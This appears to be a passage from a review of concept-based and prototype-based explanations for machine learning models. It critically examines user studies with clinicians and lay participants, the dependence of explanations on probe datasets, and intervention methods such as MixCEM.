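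Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs work best when the task is hard and the concepts are clear. Another possible reason editing seemed to help only on birds is that correct concepts improve the bird model much more than the email model. When the researchers gave the bird model the correct values for all six concepts, its accuracy on the test photographs rose from 81.4 to 100 per cent. The email model's accuracy rose only from 92.3 to about 93 per cent. Correcting every concept would therefore fix a wrong bird label but rarely a wrong email label. Developers can check how much correct concepts improve a model before they recruit participants.

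Extra information didn't significantly change overall trust ratings among the groups with support in either experiment. On birds, people with editable concepts were more confident in their own answers than people without support (median 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6). Those who edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the model would outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen its mistakes. This comparison again excludes people who could edit concepts but didn't.

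Bogani and colleagues also excluded 209 of the 551 participants in the bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without support. The checks were hidden in text on the screen, which people without support had little other reason to read. If those in this group who passed were unusually attentive, their score of 73 per cent may be too high, and the estimated benefit of support too low. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but an analysis of those 400 alone gave the same results.

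### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

An earlier pair of experiments tested CBMs with experts and lay people. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, recruited 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each classified ten images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. Everyone saw its label and its concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change each concept with a slider. Half also saw heatmaps.

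The experts made the right diagnosis 78.3 per cent of the time, more often than the model did. But no group worked without the model or saw only its label, so the experts might have done equally well without the concepts, or without any help. The available comparisons are too small to support firm conclusions. Accuracy was 81.7 per cent with heatmaps and 75.0 per cent without, a difference of four diagnoses out of 60. The seven experts who edited concepts scored 78.6 per cent, and the five who didn't scored 78.0 per cent.

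Furby and colleagues nevertheless conclude that editing concepts helped the experts calibrate their trust. The experts agreed with the model's original label on 66 per cent of the images where they edited a concept, close to the model's accuracy of 70 per cent. They agreed on 82 per cent of the other images, which the researchers interpret as too much trust. But agreeing about as often as the model is right doesn't establish appropriate reliance. If a model labels seven of ten images correctly, a doctor could accept seven labels by accepting four of the correct ones and all three wrong ones. The experts may also have edited concepts because they already disagreed with the label, in which case the editing didn't cause the lower agreement.

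The second experiment had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Furby and colleagues divided the players into eight groups of 13. Each group used either a more accurate or a less accurate model, and the groups saw different amounts of explanation. The table shows how often players chose the best move according to a strategy guide. It leaves out the groups that saw heatmaps, and its last two rows separate the players who edited concepts from those who could have but didn't.

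| What players saw | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |

This experiment included a label-only group, and players with fixed concepts chose better moves than that group (p = 0.042). The test was one-tailed, so it could detect only an improvement, and a test that also allowed for harm would give a p-value of about 0.08. Being able to edit the concepts had no significant benefit, and with the more accurate model, players with fixed concepts did best. Players who edited did well with the less accurate model, but only 23 of the 52 who could edit chose to, which raises the same self-selection problem as with the sparrows.

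Everyone played the first of 15 games without the model and chose the best move 74.4 per cent of the time. No group played the other 14 without it, so the later improvement could have come from practice as well as from the model.

Furby and colleagues also compare the players' agreement with the wrong accuracy figures. They give the two models' accuracy as 99.8 and 96.4 per cent, which are the shares of concepts the models predicted correctly. The models' suggested moves were correct 98.9 and 81.3 per cent of the time. Players agreed with the less accurate model 74.6 per cent of the time, which is about 7 points below its accuracy on moves, rather than the 22 points obtained from the concept figure.

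Koh and colleagues had shown that a CBM's label improves when the corrections come from a dataset. The most informative result is that when real people changed the concepts, the concepts usually became more accurate, but the label improved only with the less accurate Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models weigh concepts differently. However, the researchers classified 160 of the players' 243 changes not as corrections but as adjustments that tested the model's reaction or expressed doubt, and players later reversed 60 changes. The sliders may have encouraged this, because they allowed values such as 0.4 for a concept that is either present or absent. Bogani and colleagues used on–off switches for that reason.

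### Concepts as lessons

Concept explanations could also make people better at a task they later do without the model. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) tested this in *State2Explanation* with two games. In one experiment, 75 participants played Connect 4, where players drop tokens into columns and try to get four in a row. In the other, 105 participants steered a spacecraft to a landing in Lunar Lander. Everyone played three scored games alone, watched a well-trained program play, and then played three more games alone.

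The study had four groups of participants. One learned nothing about the program's moves, one saw only the moves, one saw how the program valued each possible move, and one read reasons for its moves, such as that column 4 "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". In Connect 4, the group that read reasons improved significantly more than each of the other three. The group that saw only the moves corresponds to a label-only group, so the reasons seem to have helped more than the moves alone.

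In Lunar Lander, full lists of reasons were accurate but contained too much to help people significantly. The program acts many times a second, and a reason such as "decreases speed" applies to almost every action. People improved more only when Das and colleagues both kept just the reasons that mattered at that moment and grouped repeated actions into a single instruction.

Each group had only 15 people, and the scoring may have favoured the concept groups. Das and colleagues scored players by their average reward per move rather than by wins, using the reward function from the program's training. In Connect 4, this function assigned values to the same concepts that the explanations mentioned. Someone who had just read that the centre matters could raise her score by playing there, whether or not she won more often. The experiment is some evidence that people can learn from concepts, but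 it doesn't show whether concepts help people judge advice, because nobody had advice during the scored games.

### Examples compared with rules and feature scores

For tabular data, the usual alternatives to an example are a rule or a list of feature scores. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rules with examples in a system that advises people who manage their own diabetes. A rule gives the boundary that decided the advice, such as "because you plan more than 30 minutes of exercise". An example describes an earlier situation in which the same advice turned out to be right or wrong.

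*Evaluating XAI* hypothesized that rules would improve understanding, and through it performance, because they state the decision boundary explicitly, but would do little to convince people that the advice was correct. It found that rules helped participants identify the factor that had decided the advice, but neither rules nor examples enabled them to predict what the system would advise next.

Both results make sense. An example, like a bare prototype, doesn't show which of the shared features mattered. A rule identifies the deciding factor, but only for one piece of advice, and the boundaries may differ tomorrow. Someone who knows that factor can object if the system has wrong information about it, for example if she has cancelled her exercise, but she still can't tell whether the boundary is medically sound. An earlier situation in which the advice worked is more relevant to that question,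 provided it resembles the present one. Since these examples are whole situations, the results don't carry over to prototypical parts, such as MEDIC's short lists of conditions.

People shown feature scores have often come closer to a model's accuracy without exceeding it. In one experiment that Bansal and colleagues cite, people estimated house prices with an average error of $331,000 on their own and $232,000 with a model that showed its most important features. The model alone had an error of $200,000.

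*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) found that example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones and helped people and model together to outperform either alone. Feature-based explanations did not improve people's decisions and made them rely more on the model when it was wrong. The researchers attribute the difference to people's intuitions about the outcome, the features and the model's limits.

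Examples can give users a reason to doubt a prediction in a way that feature scores can't. If a model predicts that an applicant will repay a loan, but two of the three most similar earlier applicants defaulted, the user can see that the prediction might be wrong. A list that gives income 40 per cent of the weight and debt 30 per cent doesn't show this, and it may look equally plausible whether the prediction is right or wrong.

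This advantage depends on which examples the user sees. The nearest past cases can contradict the model's prediction if they are shown with their real outcomes, but prototypes selected to support the predicted class can't, because they all belong to that class. The woodpecker patches in a typical ProtoPNet explanation are prototypes of this kind, so the finding by Chen, Liao and colleagues is better evidence for showing similar past cases than for showing prototypes. The finding also mainly compares example-based explanations with feature-based ones. Since the feature-based explanations increased over-reliance, example-based ones could do better and still help users little more than the predicted label alone.

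## Studies with clinicians

Clinicians judge an explanation against their own criteria. A dermatologist who reads "black dots at the edge of the lesion" has learned what such dots mean, while most volunteers who classified sparrows probably had no opinion about what a striped chest indicates. Clinicians in these studies also judge images of real patients, but usually without the medical history they would have in a clinic.

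Researchers partly compensate for small samples of clinicians by giving each person many images. Ten people who judge 65 images each produce 650 answers, enough to measure fairly precisely how well those ten did. But the sample is still only ten when predicting how other clinicians would react. Furby and colleagues' study of 12 dermatology experts was also limited because nobody worked without the model's concepts. Studies with sonographers and dermatologists have since tested the prediction and the explanation in separate steps.

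### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The ages ranged from 13 to 42 weeks. The clinicians assessed the same 65 images in three stages, at least 24 hours apart. They worked without the model in the first stage, saw its estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and an explanation in the third.

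The model was a version of ProtoPNet that chose among 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. In an ordinary ProtoPNet, the four prototypes displayed would have covered only 42 per cent of the model's reasoning on average. Nicolson and colleagues removed small weights and retrained the model, which raised the figure to 80 per cent. They also let each prototype count towards several age ranges, because neighbouring ranges share features.

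| Measure | Alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate reduced the error significantly (p = 0.008), but the explanation's further reduction of 1.4 days was not significant (p = 0.6). The test treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes real effects harder to detect. A paired test on the ten individual changes in error listed in the paper is also not significant (p of about 0.35). The explanation's average effect could plausibly range from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days, so the study can't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

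The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, and the clinicians would have done better by copying it, even in the third stage. But sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, and they aren't trained to judge age by eye. They were probably the best-qualified people for this task, but they weren't experts in it, so the size of their disadvantage doesn't apply in a clinic where they can take measurements.

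The fixed order of the stages also limits the comparison. The third stage was everyone's third attempt at the task, so the error could have fallen through practice or risen through boredom. A second group that repeated the second stage without explanations would have shown how much the error changed for these reasons.

### Measuring reliance on a number

When the answer is a number, people can follow advice partway. Nicolson and colleagues measured this with the weight of advice:

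weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220, and her final answer is 213. The weight of advice is (200 − 213) / (200 − 220) = 0.65, so she moved 65 per cent of the way towards the model. A value of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the model's. The value is negative if she moved away from the model's estimate and above 1 if she overshot it. The researchers excluded images for which the first estimate was within a week of the model's, because they counted the two as agreeing. Adding explanations raised the average weight of advice from 0.65 to 0.71, but the increase was not significant.

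This measure doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. Changing her estimate from 200 to 213 days reduces the sonographer's error from 22 days to 9 if the true age is 222 days, but increases it from 1 day to 12 if the true age is 201 days.

The measure of appropriate reliance compares the model's error with that of the person's first estimate, and any move towards the model counts as relying on it. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff for a "correct" estimate, but it can classify a good decision as over-reliance. Suppose the true age is 200 days, the first estimate is 205 and the model's estimate is 193. Because the model's error is two days larger, a sonographer who moves to exactly 200 counts as over-relying on it, even though her answer is correct. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether relying on the model was justified, not whether the estimate improved.

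Explanations had no significant effect on this measure either (p = 0.3). In the third stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, which fits the finding that the clinicians would have done better by copying the model.

### Ten clinicians, different reactions

With explanations, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate and four less accurate, with changes in error ranging from a decrease of 7.1 days to an increase of 4.6. One of the two who improved most said that seeing which parts of the image the model used had increased their trust, and their agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent. Another clinician stopped revealing the model's predictions, writing that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Their agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent, and their error rose by 4.4 days. A third found that the boxes and heatmaps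 were often unrelated to the test image.

Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between rating and change in error was −0.74). But none of the characteristics recorded beforehand, such as age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not use them to decide who should see the explanations.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that explanations helped some clinicians and hindered others. The participants' comments make this plausible, but some of the difference between them may be ordinary variation between attempts. For example, two participants kept every estimate within the model's range in both stages, and their errors still changed by −1.1 and +0.4 days. A participant who followed the model unusually little in the second stage also had more room to improve in the third, with or without an explanation.

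Explanations did not increase trust, although the researchers had expected them to. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but neither change was significant. The clinicians' comfort with using such a system in their own practice fell significantly, from 4.3 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end. Their confidence in their own estimates rose significantly when they saw explanations, but only by 0.06 points, and the researchers note that some may have felt surer simply because it was their third attempt.

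Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations did not match the way clinicians work. Sonographers reason from measurements and anatomical landmarks, while ProtoPNet's explanations are based on visual resemblance. None of the participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before.

### Explanations from dermatologists' own criteria

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) bases its explanations on features that clinicians already use, such as "grey patterns" for melanoma and "only one pattern and only one colour" for nevi (harmless moles). Fourteen dermatologists marked these features on 3,611 images. A classifier trained on these annotations predicts the features and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. It therefore resembles a concept bottleneck model with a counting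 rule as its label predictor. The explanation names the features and outlines them on the image.

In the study, 116 clinicians worked first alone, then with the predicted diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 66.2 per cent alone and 72.3 per cent with the prediction. It was 73.2 per cent with the explanation added, which was not a significant improvement (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same. The study used familiar criteria and a much larger sample than the ultrasound study, but most of the gain again came from the prediction.

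Confidence and trust increased significantly. Chanda and colleagues report average increases of 12 per cent in confidence and 18 per cent in trust, but the average scores rose by only roughly 3.5 per cent each, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image. Such averages exaggerate gains, because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100 per cent while a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only −50 per cent.

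When the classifier was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 67.9 per cent with them. The increase was not significant, but helpful explanations would have lowered the rate.

Dermatologists apply their criteria differently, which makes those criteria harder to use. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of features as twice the number of shared features divided by the combined length of the lists, so two lists of two features that share one score 0.5. The overlap averaged 0.28 between pairs of clinicians who judged the same image and 0.27 between a clinician and the classifier. The classifier's explanations therefore overlapped with a clinician's about as much as another clinician's did, but both overlaps were low.

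One of the dermatologists who annotated the images had labelled most nevi "melanoma simulator", so the classifier often gave this as its reason for diagnosing a nevus, and many participants disagreed with it. When clinician and classifier both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher when their reasons overlapped more (a correlation of 0.23). For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative.

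A second study did find a significant gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images with the classifier's prediction, then the same images with both the prediction and explanations. Their accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (p = 0.013), or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

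The researchers offer several reasons why this result differs from the earlier one. The classifier was better, participants didn't have to rate their confidence and trust, and the explanation showed only the feature the classifier was most confident about. The last would be a useful lesson for designers, but the study can't isolate its effect because all three changed together.

Seeing the same images a second time might also have helped the dermatologists. Chanda and colleagues doubt this mattered much, since doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But they could improve without remembering any images, just by getting used to the task and the classifier. In the eye-tracking data, the dermatologists' agreement with the classifier rose from 644 to 658 of 753 cases. The classifier scored 86.5 per cent on its main test set, so following it more often would probably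 have raised their accuracy even if the explanations had only made it more persuasive.

The two studies also differ on who benefits from explanations. In the first, people with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) gained slightly more. The second found no such relationship with years of experience.

### A radiologist rates mammography prototypes

Researchers can ask an expert whether prototypes make medical sense before testing whether they improve diagnoses. In the doctoral thesis *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) trained a ProtoPNet to classify breast masses in mammograms as benign or malignant. A radiologist with 16 years of experience rated how specific each prototype was to its class. She considered about half of the benign prototypes acceptable and about 88 per cent of the malignant ones good. These percentages are based on very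 few images, since the model had only 11 benign and 18 malignant prototypes.

Carloni's explanation for the difference is that an irregular outline in a single view is enough to make a radiologist suspicious, but calling a mass benign requires checking for typical benign features in two views and ruling out overlapping tissue. A patch from one image can't show all that, so better training might not fix the benign prototypes.

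The radiologist also compared regions of 30 test images with their best-matching prototypes and found 20 of the pairs clinically similar. That is a larger share than Davoodi and colleagues' lay participants accepted for any network, but Carloni acknowledges that other radiologists might have disagreed. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024), which applied computational measures to the same mammogram collection, also found irrelevant prototypes and prototypes that mixed different kinds of abnormality.

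Finally, she rated the full explanations and found them convincing for 89 per cent of the masses the model had called malignant and 50 per cent of those it had called benign. But across the whole test set, about a third of the masses the model called malignant were benign. If her 30 images were typical, she must have found some explanations for wrong diagnoses convincing. These ratings therefore can't replace a test in which radiologists diagnose the masses themselves.

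### Why a review reports more gains

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies and found more favourable results. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported gains, six mixed results, four no effect and one harm. The review does not include Nicolson and colleagues' study or those of Chanda and colleagues.

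Part of the contrast comes from the baseline. Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with either a model without explanations or no model at all, so in some studies the prediction alone may account for the gain. They don't report how many of the 23 studies separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Jin and colleagues did so in one of them, where 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a heatmap as well. The review cites the rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent as a positive effect, although the gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. By the same standard, the fall from 23.5 to 14.3 days in the ultrasound study would count as a success for prototypes.

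The review also contains little evidence about prototypes and concepts. Of the 51 studies, 37 used heatmaps or other scores for parts of the input, 11 used examples and six used concepts (some used more than one type). The review's tables place nine of the 34 decision studies under examples or concepts, and a tenth showed doctors similar past cases. Only three of these ten used prototypes, and several of the others used counterfactual images.

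Ud Din and colleagues consider the results for example-based methods the most consistently positive, but the study they regard as strongest, by Mertes and colleagues, compared counterfactuals with heatmaps among 118 people who were not medical experts. Cabitza and colleagues showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and the clinicians' accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent. Gallée and colleagues showed six clinicians prototypes together with scores for medical attributes, and the clinicians became more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions.

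The most suggestive comparison between concept explanations and heatmaps comes from two studies of prostate scans. Seven radiologists in a study by Hamm and colleagues benefited from concept explanations, while ten in a study by Gulum and colleagues rated heatmaps poorly and complained that the heatmaps marked the wrong places. Because the studies also differed in design, they don't establish which kind of explanation is better, but they do give a reason to test both with the same radiologists.

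Most of the studies were small, with a median of ten participants, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Four studies took place during real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions with heatmaps while they treated patients, and did not change their diagnoses. Another, by Bashir and colleagues, tested concept explanations for fetal ultrasound with 46 clinicians from six hospitals. The clinicians found the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases, but the study is not among the 34 that measured decisions.

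## Where explanations and findings fail to carry over to other tasks

Most studies so far have used one model, one dataset and one kind of user. An analyst who swaps the labelled images used to produce a concept explanation may get a different explanation of the same model. A user's corrections may stop working on unfamiliar inputs. Many methods can explain only class labels. A benefit found with one group on one task may disappear with other people or another task.

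### One model, two sets of labelled images

Most post-hoc concept methods need a probe dataset, a set of labelled images that defines each concept. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the explanation depends on this dataset. They explained the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both label objects and their parts.

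One method used a regression to predict the network's output from the concepts labelled in each image, with a penalty to keep the list of concepts short. The table shows the concepts with the largest weights for four of the scenes.

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
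| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | mic, book, paper |

The network is the same in both columns, but dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. An auditor who saw only the Pascal column might suspect that the network recognises cornfields partly by dogs. The penalty may exaggerate differences between the columns' explanations, because this kind of regression can drop either of two concepts that usually appear together, such as a grandstand and a scoreboard.

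NetDissect, which names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them, also gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the dataset. For example, it named one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron could respond to both concepts, but its score for the other dataset's concept was usually below NetDissect's threshold.

For the third method, TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed concept activation vectors (CAVs) for 32 concepts that were common enough in the two datasets. The vectors detected their concepts well in both, yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. For "rock" it was −0.02, so two analysts who test "rock" with different images would be testing almost unrelated directions. Some of this difference is ordinary instability. When Schmalwasser and colleagues changed only the random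 images, standard CAVs for one concept had an average similarity of 0.40. They used a different network, so the comparison is rough, but the lower similarity across datasets suggests that the concept images matter a lot too.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This is sensible but expensive, because few large datasets have concept labels, and a hospital would probably have to label its own scans. An analyst with two probe datasets can at least see which concepts appear in the explanations from both, as "bed" does for bedrooms.

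### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation that a network recognises bedrooms by their beds can be correct only if the network can detect beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a standard network's activations, and compared their accuracy with that of the explained models at recognising classes. They measured accuracy by normalised average precision, which is high when images that contain the concept rank above those that don't, and puts rare and common concepts on the same scale. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. On CUB, it was 2.3 per cent for the concepts and 65.9 per cent for the species.

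They then looked at explanations from IBD, a method that splits a prediction into a weighted sum of concept vectors and a remainder. For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. The bathroom scene scored 43.3, and all five of its concepts scored lower, meaning they were harder to learn: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6).

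Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This is too strict as a rule, because it would exclude toilets from explanations of bathrooms over a gap of 3.4 points, and even an unreliable sign of a bathtub can raise the bathroom score a little. The comparison also favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier. But using activations from a scene-trained network made no significant difference, so this advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 9.6 for screen doors is a good reason to doubt that the network relies on them much.

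### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how many concepts people can handle, with 125 participants from Mechanical Turk. Three groups saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see. The interface used the ticks to calculate scores for four scenes, and participants chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images per scene instead of concepts.

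| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's scene identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the model's scene had the highest score when the scores were calculated from the concepts participants ticked. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The study included only photographs for which the true concept labels led to the model's answer, so ticking the concepts correctly would have given 100 per cent. So more than a third of the answers were wrong only because people misjudged what was in the picture.

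Participants also chose their preferred length after seeing how many of the model's predictions each length would explain correctly. Of the five options, 28 per cent of participants chose 8 concepts, 33 per cent chose 16, 21 per cent chose 32 and only 6 per cent chose 64. From this and the recognition results, Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 concepts. The evidence for that exact number is weak, because no participants were tested on recognising 64 concepts and accuracy in identifying the scene barely changed between 8 and 32. Thirty-two is the longest list that a fair share of lay people preferred, and developers debugging a model might accept more.

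Any limit of this size becomes a problem as the number of classes grows. With four classes, eight yes-or-no concepts are enough for every pair of classes to differ in at least five, so one mistake needn't change the answer. But eight concepts have only 256 combinations. If 200 species shared them, most combinations would belong to some species, and a single mistake would usually change the predicted species. Extra concepts make the species easier to separate but give the user more to check. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model (CBM) for CUB uses 112 concepts.

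Leaving concepts out has a drawback too, since it lowers accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, trained ordinary CBMs on all 112 of CUB's concepts and on a random quarter of them, which is fewer than 32. Accuracy fell from 71.0 to 56.5 per cent with the smaller set. On a dataset of 50 animal classes, keeping a random tenth of the 85 concepts lowered it from 87.5 to 76.3 per cent. A careful selection would presumably lose less. An explanation of one prediction can be shorter than the model's full list of concepts, but a user who wants to correct the model has to check every concept that matters to any plausible class.

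### Corrections that stop working on unfamiliar images

Developers often compensate for a short concept list by passing extra information from the image to the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that this makes interventions, in which a user corrects concept values, much less effective on images unlike the training data.

In an ordinary CBM, a correction inserts a constant, so once a user has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same numbers for a noisy photograph as for a clean one and gives the same answer. A concept embedding model (CEM) instead calculates two lists of numbers for each concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them:

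concept vector = p × present vector + (1 − p) × absent vector

A correction sets p, the predicted probability that the concept is present, to 1 or 0, but the vector it selects is still computed from the image. Suppose the present vector for "striped chest" is (1.0, 0.4) in a clean photograph and (0.2, 1.9) in a noisy one. After a correction to "present" on the noisy photograph, the label predictor gets (0.2, 1.9), which may be unlike any vector in its training data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

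Researchers added random specks to test photographs and then corrected randomly chosen concepts. Once every concept had its true value, the ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) was as accurate on the noisy photographs as on clean ones, but the concept embedding model (CEM) was still significantly less accurate on the noisy ones.

Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a part calculated from the image:

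present vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × image part

The absent vector has the same form. H(p) measures the model's uncertainty about the concept, from 0 when it is certain to 1 when p is 0.5. The image part keeps 92 per cent of its strength at p = 0.99 and 53 per cent at p = 0.9, and disappears at p = 0.5. If noise makes the model unsure, a correction therefore inserts a nearly constant value, as in an ordinary CBM. Training also penalises label errors that the model makes when it uses only the fixed parts and the true concepts, and randomly removes image parts so that the model can work without them.

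On clean photographs with a quarter of CUB's concepts, MixCEM was about as accurate as the CEM (74.5 and 74.4 per cent). For noisy photographs, the researchers' minimum standard was that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best guess from the corrected concepts alone. Among models that let additional information through, only MixCEM usually met this standard. The largest reported improvement over the CEM was about 48 per cent, on the animals with a tenth of the concepts.

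Without corrections, both models did badly. When noise affected 5 per cent of the pixels, MixCEM was 29.7 per cent accurate with a quarter of CUB's concepts, and the CEM was 24.1 per cent accurate. MixCEM therefore makes a failing model easier to correct, but doesn't make it reliable.

A second test used bird photographs in which the background indicated the species during training but not during testing. When the concept list was incomplete and every available concept was corrected, MixCEM scored more than 10 points higher in accuracy than IntCEM, a CEM trained specifically for interventions. When the list was complete and no concepts were corrected, another model, ProbCBM, did better than MixCEM. MixCEM's uncertainty measure may be less useful for this kind of change, because a model can be confidently wrong about a bird in front of a misleading background.

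The corrections in these experiments came from the datasets' labels, which amounts to assuming that an expert can still recognise every concept. That is optimistic for a blurred x-ray, and even more so for CUB, where the labels are set at the species level. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that MixCEM may fail when the expert can't recognise the concept, and that corrections don't always restore full accuracy when the concept list is incomplete.

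### Outputs that aren't classes

ProtoPNet's cluster cost, separation cost and replacement step all require class labels. The similarity score doesn't involve classes, so developers can reuse it for other outputs. TCAV's directional derivative also works for any output that is a single number, such as a predicted age. But the TCAV score is a share of the photographs in one class, so an analyst would have to define a group to replace the class, such as people with a predicted age over 60. CBMs need the least change, because Koh and colleagues' knee model already predicts a numerical grade, with a loss that measures the distance from the true grade.

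For regression, where the output is a number, the simplest solution is to divide the range into classes, as Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues did with fetal age. Two scans on either side of a boundary then belong to different classes even if the fetuses differ in age by only a day, and the separation cost pushes their prototypes apart. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest spreading prototypes across the continuous range instead. Each prototype could have its own value, and the prediction could be the average of these values, weighted by similarity. If prototypes at 140, 154 and 210 days have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the prediction is 84 + 46.2 + 21 = 151.2 days. The separation cost would then have to grow with the difference in age. Such an average cannot fall outside the range of the prototypes' values, so the model would underestimate the age of any fetus older than its oldest prototype.

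In segmentation, the model labels every pixel, for instance as road or pavement. ProtoPNet keeps only a prototype's highest score in the image and discards its position, but a segmentation model needs a score at every position. The usual 7 by 7 grid is also too coarse, since each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a standard 224 by 224 input. An input of that size has 50,176 labels, so the explanation has to cover regions instead of pixels, and someone has to decide where each region ends. TCAV has a similar problem, because the analyst must choose which pixels' scores to add up before calculating a derivative.

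Data streams, such as a bank's daily loan applications, cause problems for explanations even when the output is a class. The relationship between inputs and labels can change over time. Researchers call this concept drift, using "concept" in a different sense. An applicant who was typical five years ago may be unusual now, so an old exemplar can mislead users even if the model has learned from newer data. Retraining the network changes its activations, so old CAVs no longer apply. Karolczak and Stefanowski propose storing prototypes in a memory that the model revisits, so that it can learn new patterns without losing old ones. Users would also need to know whether a new explanation reflects a change in the applicants or in the model.

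These proposals have not been tested. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe regression and segmentation as marginal topics in research on explanations, and note that feature scores and counterfactuals have the same limits.

### Anticipating a driving agent

Control has received more attention. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny et al., 2023) introduced a prototype layer that fits around a trained agent. The layer measures how similar the current situation is to prototypical situations, using the same logarithmic score as ProtoPNet, and calculates each action from a weighted sum of these similarities. Kenny et al. report that users calibrated their trust better and performed better with this layer than with standard explanations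 or none.

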